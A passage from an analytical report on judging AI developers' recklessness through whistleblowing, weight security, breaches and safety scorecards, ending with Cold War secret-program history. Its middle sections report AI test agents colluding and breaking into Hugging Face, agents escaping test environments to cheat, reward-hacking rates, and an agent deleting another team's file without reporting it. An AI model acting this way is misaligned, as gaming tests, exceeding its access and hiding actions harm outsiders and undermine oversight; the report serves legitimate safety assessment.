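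Company whistleblowing policies can go further than the law, but outsiders can judge them only if they are published. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy, and noted that it did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. A published policy does not show how managers treat the people who use it. Better evidence would be the number of reports each year, how many led to a change, and whether the people who made them still worked there a year later.

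### Surveys and petitions

An anonymous survey could reach the employees who neither resign nor speak out, but nobody appears to have published a safety climate survey like the one at American nuclear sites for any leading AI developer. The companies presumably ask their own staff similar questions and keep the answers private.

The closest published survey covers what companies should do. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take part, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that AGI developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. Respondents from the companies tended to agree with the proposed safety practices more than the others did. A company that skips these steps would therefore struggle to claim that its profession considers them unreasonable.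 However, respondents were not asked whether their employers took these steps.

Petitions can show what the remaining staff think. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatures from OpenAI. Concern about the pace of development extends well beyond the few people who resign. But signing a call for the whole industry to slow down does not accuse one's own employer, and it feels safer when hundreds of colleagues have also signed. To compare companies, an observer would need to know what share of each company's staff signed and whether managers encouraged or discouraged it.

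## Security practices and known breaches

If a developer guards its model weights badly, someone else can steal the model, and the danger then depends on the thief's care as well as the developer's. Strong security also costs money and slows research, so how much security a developer adopts may show how it treats other precautions with the same drawbacks.

Stealing a model is attractive because models cost far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model of that era would have cost less than a cent per thousand words. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it with nobody watching for misuse.

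The harm a stolen model could do depends on its capabilities. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star, 2024, reprinted from the *New York Times*). Less than two years later, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, according to The Next Web. The same security lapse could therefore be much more dangerous in 2026 than in 2024.

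Even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from copying its product, so security is good evidence of concern for others only when a company spends more on it than protecting its profits requires. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI developers with better security are also more careful in other respects. BP's refineries are a reason not to assume they are, since injury rates there improved while the risk of an explosion grew.

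### RAND's five levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

- Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, including hackers who attack targets at random.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort and move on if it fails.
- SL3 stops criminal gangs and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most of the routine operations of the world's leading state hacking groups.
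- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

A company can reach the lowest level largely by buying standard products and using them properly. The upper levels require changes to how the company operates. At SL4, it puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals and vets its investors. At SL5, it keeps weights on an isolated network except when customers are using the model, and engineers may not connect an outside device to that network even to fix an urgent fault. Accepting such restrictions would show that a developer is willing to sacrifice other goals for security, while reaching SL2 mostly shows competence.

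RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements, appeared in 2026.

A claim to have reached one of the upper levels would still be partly a matter of opinion. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of success in each category, the chance of at least one success would be 37%. Closing one category completely would lower it only to 34%.

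### Where developers say they stand

Developers rarely say which level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate.

Anthropic gives more detail than most developers, but uses its own terms. In its February 2026 policy, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against.

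Anthropic now includes protection against theft by states only among its recommendations for the whole industry. The company thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can significantly help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or can greatly accelerate AI research. It does not promise to provide that security unilaterally, and Williams and Freund say this weakens its commitments on future security.

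Anthropic could therefore keep every promise in the policy while holding a model that, by the company's own recommendations, needs better protection. Whether that would be reckless depends on whether the company could reasonably do more. Karnofsky thought that only a long halt in development would give it enough time, but the six-week delay in November 2026, partly meant to make the weights harder to steal, shows that at least a short halt was feasible.

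### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders have very little information about AI developers' security practices. In the study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues looked for three things related to the security of model weights: a description of the company's protective measures, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The 16 companies scored 17% on average, about a third of their overall average, and 11 of them scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of a possible fifteen points.

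These scores measure disclosure, so they are almost no help in judging which companies have good security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its defenses for security reasons, so a company that scored zero could have no defenses or excellent ones that it keeps secret. They also argue that most companies could reveal somewhat more without helping an attacker. For example, a developer could publish how many people can access its weights, or have an outside firm try to steal them and report whether it succeeded.

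The Future of Life Institute says in its 2026 index that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It instead looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This doesn't show whether the weights are secure, since a company could test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still store the weights carelessly.

The sign hardly applies to developers that publish their weights, because there is nothing left to steal. An observer has to judge the decision to publish instead.

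### Three confirmed failures

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights had leaked, and it cited reports about Meta and Mistral. Both companies also publish the weights of other models, so the leaks are weak evidence of how they would guard a model they considered dangerous. Three later disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative, although none involved a known theft of weights.

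Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the police. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when two anonymous sources spoke to the *Times*. According to The Star, the executives reasoned that the hacker had not taken customer or partner information and seemed to be a private individual with no foreign government ties. They may have been right about the hacker, but they did not ask the FBI, which was better placed to check.

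The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, but leaked ideas can matter too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique, and that some of these techniques could make dangerous AI easier to build. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner to send the board his memo about weak security, so an observer should not count the breach and the memo as two independent warnings.

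The second failure became public much faster. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a small group in a private online forum began using the model without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had stolen from another company to guess where to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group still had access when the story appeared. So Anthropic had either not noticed the intruders or failed to shut them out.

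Anthropic confirmed it was investigating and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights, and the group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. The lapse is still embarrassing because restricting access was the company's main safeguard for this model. Before the announcement, Anthropic had also left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database.

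In the third case, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI's systems under a company program that pays outsiders to find flaws. They used Anthropic's Claude and needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They found a way in on July 25, 2026, and reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, company software. OpenAI paid the firm $6,500 and says it fixed the flaws. The story became public in mid-September, about eight weeks after the discovery, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026).

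OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that attackers had compromised two employees' devices by tampering with widely used software, and had reached some of the company's internal source code. Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack* says the company found no sign that the attackers had taken customer data or its most important intellectual property.

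All the 2026 cases involved a contractor or third-party software. Hacktron, for example, got in through a flaw in the program that runs OpenAI's public forum. An observer who studied only a developer's own security policy would have missed these weak points.

### What a breach says about the developer

RAND's levels help interpret a breach, because a break-in by a weak attacker is much stronger evidence of recklessness than one by a strong attacker. Suppose that a top-priority state operation would succeed against 95% of reckless developers and 80% of careful ones, while an amateur would succeed against 30% of reckless developers and 3% of careful ones. An observer who starts with a 20% chance that a developer is reckless should raise it to 23% after a state breaks in and to 71% after an amateur does.

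None of the attackers in the three main cases appears to have been a state, which counts against OpenAI and Anthropic. But successful attacks on the weights by amateurs would be worse. The Mythos group had an insider's help, and Hacktron's researchers were professionals with a powerful AI model. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said that anyone could now buy such tools for $200 a month, and that he did not think OpenAI had been neglecting its security. If he is right, AI has made ordinary attackers stronger, and defenses that deserved an SL2 rating in 2024 may no longer deserve it.

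Hacktron's success also counts partly in OpenAI's favor. RAND lists payments for reporting flaws among the SL2 measures, and a developer without such a program might have had the same flaws and never heard about them. Even a careful company can be hacked, so the 2023 breach looks worse mainly because executives chose to keep it secret.

The public record also leaves out the most serious attackers. The Mythos group demonstrated its access to a journalist, and Hacktron published an account of its work, but a spy would not reveal a breach. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that a developer has not been breached. If there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a developer's weights, and the public would hear about only one such theft in ten, the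 absence of a report lowers that chance only to 28%.

The law does little to fill this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report the theft of model weights to the state only if it results in death or injury.

### Secrecy and control of the model

Strong security can also protect a developer from scrutiny. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the model weights to a few dozen people at most, and RAND's upper security levels include close monitoring of staff. These measures make theft harder, but they also leave fewer potential witnesses and make it riskier for an employee to show an outside evaluator something alarming.

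A developer can secure its weights and still let auditors use the model, read test results and interview staff. If it cites security as a reason for hiding safety test results, an observer should ask how a thief could use them. Sometimes the concern is valid, since test results can reveal a valuable technique or a way around a safeguard. This is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for mishandling information is so hard to judge from outside. Secret state programs are even harder to judge because almost everything in them is classified.

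Protection against theft is also little evidence that a developer can control its own model. RAND's levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A model that behaves dangerously while its developer is using it would be just as dangerous at SL5 if the developer gave it the same access to other computers. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Better protection of the weights would not have helped the company detect what the agents were doing.

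Some precautions help with both problems. Detailed logs can expose a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model, and a limit on how fast data can leave a building would slow either one's attempt to copy the weights. Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. Such monitoring is more relevant than an SL rating to judging whether a developer can control its models, provided that someone at the company reads the alerts and can stop the model in time.

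## Scorecards compared with what happened next

Few people have time to study six signs at a dozen companies, so several organizations do this and publish grades. The grades are dated, so anyone can compare them with what the developers' systems did afterward. The comparison is difficult because the two developers with the best grades also had the most publicized AI agent incidents of 2026.

### How an index turns evidence into a grade

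The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to June 3, using 37 indicators that range from a company's legal structure to its models' scores on safety benchmarks. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six domain grades.

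The index covers governance, leadership statements and published commitments in some detail. Its coverage of safety culture is mainly about whether staff can safely report concerns. It has no indicator for departures of safety staff or for how well a company guards its weights in practice. It also covers matters outside the six signs, such as safety research and military use.

All six domains count equally, so ten indicators about sharing information have the same weight as four about existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Averaging can also hide a failure. A company with an A (4.0) in five domains and an F (0) in the sixth would score 3.3, a B+, even if its failings in the sixth caused its next accident.

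Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's score is so close to a grade boundary that the institute printed it as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

The rankings can also change quickly. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, which may partly explain its fall.

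In all six domains, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's was at least as high as Google DeepMind's. This consistent ranking might reflect how careful each company is in general, or how much it discloses, since the experts mostly saw what companies had chosen to publish. The experts may also have let a good impression in one domain influence their grades in another.

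The institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify companies' claims, and has to assume that official reports are true. It also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When assessing whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

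### Grading the documents alone

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, published a narrower scorecard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 100% would mean meeting the highest standard on every criterion. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by using commitments that others had already made.

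Risk culture was one of the weakest areas, with eight of the twelve companies scoring 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work and to hold safety drills. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI scored 50%, partly because it said it might survey its employees about important future developments in AI.

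These ratings, like the study of the White House commitments, measure what companies publish, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that xAI had committed to sharing its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation.

They also found that companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that companies with weaker models can publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

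The table compares the two scorecards. The framework ratings for Anthropic apply to a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

| Developer | Index score, July 2026 | Governance | Existential safety | Framework rating, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | D | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 21% |
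| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No framework |

The five developers on both lists appear in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own section on safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Graders who read the same documents will often agree, even when the documents are misleading.

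### The agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The index had ranked OpenAI second of nine, based on evidence collected until about five weeks before the break-in.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded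 that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

Anthropic, which the index ranked first, had incidents too. According to The Decoder, METR said Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

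The index's ranking was a poor guide to which companies' agents would break into other people's computers. The experts' comments were more useful. They had noticed that OpenAI finished its outside testing only after "some period of broad internal use", and the institute had advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The break-in happened during internal testing and involved a model that the public could not use. The experts had also given no company more than a D+ for existential safety. But the index contains dozens of criticisms, so a few would probably have fitted any accident.

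The incident also makes OpenAI's best result harder to interpret. The experts judged OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, partly because it tests its models for a broad range of dangers, and the agents escaped from a test of this kind. A company that never tested its agents' hacking skills could not have had this accident, but it would know less about what its models could do.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was reckless, because that depends largely on what its managers knew before July and could have done about it. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, but its investigation did not cover them or a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. If managers understood the earlier incidents and went ahead with weak isolation, the case for recklessness is strong. If the warnings never reached them, OpenAI looks more like one of Westrum's bureaucratic organizations,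 where bad news doesn't reach the top.

METR also did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to fix, so its report is limited evidence about the company's response. Most of what the report does describe reflects well on OpenAI. The company planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when they raised questions, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents had done.

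OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Proving this would not show recklessness, because OpenAI could have failed to foresee the attack even if it was foreseeable. As in Musk's case, observers may learn more from the internal documents than from the verdict.

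### Grades compared with cheating rates

A fairer comparison would give every developer's agents the same tasks. Gray Swan, the AI security company mentioned earlier, has published one that measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the system that scores a task without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

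Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

| Developer | Rank in the index, among these four | Cheating rate | Rank by cheating rate, lowest first |
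|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4.1% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 8.0% | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 50.9% | 4 |

A rank correlation summarizes how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a developer's two ranks and n is the number of developers, the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Only Anthropic and OpenAI change places here, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. This is weak evidence, because four developers can finish in only 24 different orders. One of these matches the index exactly, and three others differ from it by a single swap of neighbors, so a random order would have a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

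Z.ai also fits the pattern. InternetUA places its model among the worst on the test but better than Grok 4.7, and the index ranks Z.ai below Google and above xAI. Adding Z.ai raises the correlation to 0.9, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 24. But the correlations with and without Z.ai both depend on using Gemini 4 Neon to represent Google. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate reported here. If it represented Google instead, both correlations would fall to 0.6.

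The gap between those two Google models is larger than the gap between Anthropic and xAI. Google's overall grade cannot explain it, since both models were developed under the same governance and published promises. Google may have trained the two differently or spent less effort on one's behavior. Anyone deciding whether to use a particular model should look at that model's results before its developer's grade.

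Other tests also rank the companies differently. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating during its tests of hacking ability. The study reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, and 9.1% and 7.8% for two Anthropic models. These rates put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which matches the index but not Gray Swan's results. The models were older, so OpenAI may have improved more by December.

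How often a single developer's models cheat can vary widely with the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of task attempts in an early version of one test. The rate also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest ones, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. However, four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions.

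Gray Swan's low figure for OpenAI seems hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents were also trying to beat a test. OpenAI may have trained its newer models differently after July. Large groups of agents can also cause serious trouble even when single agents have a low rate of cheating. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.8% chance of cheating, about ten would cheat on average, and the chance that none did would be less than one in ten thousand.

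A few cheats can then spread to other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A scorecard that tests agents one at a time could therefore rank developers correctly on ordinary tasks and still give little warning of an incident like the one in July.

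### Capability, use and disclosure

Grades and later incidents can fail to match for three reasons unrelated to how careful a developer is. Statisticians call such factors confounders because they influence the outcome and can hide or imitate the effect being measured.

Capability is the most obvious confounder. An agent that lacks the skill to break into another company's computers will have a clean record however careless its developer is. The three developers at the top of the index also make some of the most capable models, so they have more opportunities for serious accidents. But greater capability might lower Gray Swan's rates, because an agent that can finish a task honestly has less reason to cheat. That, rather than care, could explain part of the difference between OpenAI and xAI. According to 茄子, however, AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models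 and not only on what the models can do.

The amount of use matters because more agents doing more work will have more accidents. Suppose developer A's agents carry out 2 million tasks a month and cause one serious incident per 200,000 tasks, while developer B's carry out 100,000 and cause one per 20,000. A has ten incidents a month and B has five, although B's agents are ten times as likely to cause an incident on a given task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in. A developer with less computing power might take several months to run that many, which would give it more time to notice a problem.

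Outsiders also see only the incidents that somebody finds and reveals, so an open developer can look worse than a secretive one, as the more open hospital units did in Amy Edmondson's study.

The amount of cheating found can depend heavily on how closely people look. An earlier audit of the hacking benchmark Kouremetis used had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had all 1,518 of his runs individually audited, and under ordinary instructions 37.1% of the successes involved cheating. He tested different models, which may explain some of the difference. AISI found that two common checks, asking a model whether it had cheated and reading its written reasoning, both missed cases. A company that relied on those checks could honestly report a lower rate than one that inspected what its agents had actually done.

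Incident databases are a weak basis for comparing developers. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from users' public posts. An AI system rated 121 of them as severe, but nobody has verified the events. Counting the reports by developer would largely show whose agents programmers use most and complain about most online.

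Whether an observer should correct for these factors depends on the question. To judge recklessness, it makes sense to compare developers with similar models and similar amounts of use. To judge danger, correcting for capability or use would be a mistake, because more capable models do more harm if they escape, and heavy use also creates danger. Differences in disclosure are the only factor that distorts both judgments.

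Gray Swan's test removes two of the three confounders, popularity and disclosure, but not capability. It gives every model the same scenarios, and Gray Swan publishes the results itself rather than relying on developers to report their own failures. Looking at incidents with outside victims also partly solves the disclosure problem, because the victim can reveal them even if the developer doesn't want to. Hugging Face could have gone public even if OpenAI had said nothing, whereas an agent's tampering with its own developer's computers may remain secret.

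Independent investigations would help more, but the one at OpenAI depended on the company's cooperation. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during editing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should require investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

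OpenAI's terms were not unusual compared with the industry's written promises. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies zero for commitments to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones for underlying causes, preferably with independent researchers. If every developer did this by the same rules, scorecards could include incident counts without penalizing the companies that look hardest for them.

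### Adding up signs that overlap

Several bad marks on a scorecard are stronger evidence that a developer is reckless if they reflect different facts than if they all reflect the same one.

The earlier example had one sign that appears in 60% of reckless developers and 30% of careful ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If 20% of developers are reckless, seeing the sign raises the probability to 33%. Now suppose that there are three such signs and a developer shows all of them. If the signs are independent, meaning that among reckless developers, and likewise among careful ones, having one sign makes the others no more or less likely, the ratios multiply:

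1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 equal a probability of 67%. Out of 1,000 developers, about 43 of the 200 reckless ones and about 22 of the 800 careful ones would show all three signs.

At the other extreme, the three signs always occur together because they have a single cause. All three then appear in 120 of the reckless developers and 240 of the careful ones, so the second and third signs add no information and the probability stays at 33%, as it was after the first. An observer who multiplied the ratios would report 67%, twice the correct figure.

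Real signs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that 80% of the reckless developers with the first sign also have the second, compared with 60% of the careful developers with the first sign. Of those with both, 90% of the reckless ones and 80% of the careful ones have the third. Each new sign is now common even among careful developers that showed the earlier ones, so it is weaker evidence:

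2 × (80/60) × (90/80) = 3

The combined ratio is 3 instead of 8, and the probability is 43%. How much each additional sign adds depends on how much more often it appears in reckless developers than in careful ones that already look equally bad.

A scorecard could count the dispute over OpenAI's promise of computing power as three warning signs: the apparent breach as a broken commitment, Jan Leike's resignation as a safety-staff departure, and the end of his team as a weakness in governance. These signs are not independent, because the same dispute contributed to all of them. Leike's resignation still adds some information, because he also described the wider safety culture, and because another explanation for the chip shortage might have been easier to believe if he had stayed.

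The same caution applies to good marks. Anthropic's lead in most of the index's domains is weaker evidence of care than it seems, because its habit of publishing detailed documents probably helped it in several of them. Gray Swan's test results depend much less on what Anthropic writes. Agreement among that test, a former employee's testimony and the result of an outside attempt to steal the weights would be stronger evidence than agreement among six grades based largely on Anthropic's own documents.

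## What outsiders can see of secret state programs

Scorecards work only for developers that publish documents, answer questions or sell their models to people who can test them. A government could train an advanced AI system without doing any of this. Its rivals might not know that the program exists, and so couldn't judge it. Or they might know about the program but not how its managers treat risk, which is an extreme form of the problem outsiders usually have in judging AI companies.

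Intelligence agencies and scientists have faced both problems with secret nuclear and biological programs. Many of the records are now public, so we can compare what outsiders believed with what was happening.

### The Kyshtym explosion

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Ural Mountains. The tank's cooling had failed, and nobody had noticed. The authorities evacuated about 11,000 people and demolished more than 20 villages without explanation, as Thomas Rabl recounts on the Environment & Society Portal.

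Within eight months, the CIA had heard talk of an accident from Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair, according to an American regulator's paper posted on The Black Vault. Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. The public had only scattered newspaper stories until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in England, wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded.

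Many Western experts did not believe him. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal memo, calls a massive explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event" and dismisses most of the agency's own reports as exaggeration or hearsay. If the CIA ever had the clear picture that Rabl describes, some of its analysts no longer believed it by 1978. In 1979 a group of American scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that such an explosion was "most improbable", because engineers could predict how much heat the waste would produce and make the cooling highly reliable. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes the passage. The scientists were assuming a competent plant, but the Soviet plant had not taken these precautions.

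Medvedev had found much of his evidence in ordinary scientific journals, where Soviet ecologists had published studies of plants and animals in radioactive surroundings. He worked out from the species where the research must have taken place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed more than 150 such articles and agreed that a large area was contaminated, but the articles did not reveal the cause. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982) agreed that the area was contaminated but blamed years of Soviet carelessness rather than a waste accident. There had been an accident, but they were partly right, because the plant had also carelessly dumped waste into a river and made people downstream ill.

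The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989, almost 32 years after it happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* (1989). American officials had their own reasons for saying little before then, and the 1978 memo advised against releasing an account of the accident while Americans were debating the safety of nuclear power and waste. A government with its own AI program might similarly keep quiet about a rival's accident, so the public might not learn of it even if spies had.

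### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October, and more detailed stories followed early in 1980. American analysts then knew where to look, and they reexamined satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defense minister in evidence the United States had held for months.

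The CIA was cautious at first, noting in October 1979 that it would be surprising if the Soviets were working with a germ for which they had no effective antidote or vaccine. As with Kyshtym, analysts doubted that an accident had happened partly because they expected a secret program to take sensible precautions.

By 1980 the agency considered a leak the most likely explanation, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom it consulted, had good reasons for doubt. Most of the reports came secondhand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that proved unsubstantiated. As late as 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992, and Meselson's team then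 visited the city and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the compound.

The missing filter was evidence of incompetence. The Soviet military then set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where scientists produced a strain of anthrax three times as lethal, and that response was evidence of recklessness. But outsiders usually can't see how a secret program responds to bad news, because the response is kept secret too.

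### Defectors from the Soviet bioweapons program

The Sverdlovsk compound belonged to a much larger program. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and a year later it founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed such weapons. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff.

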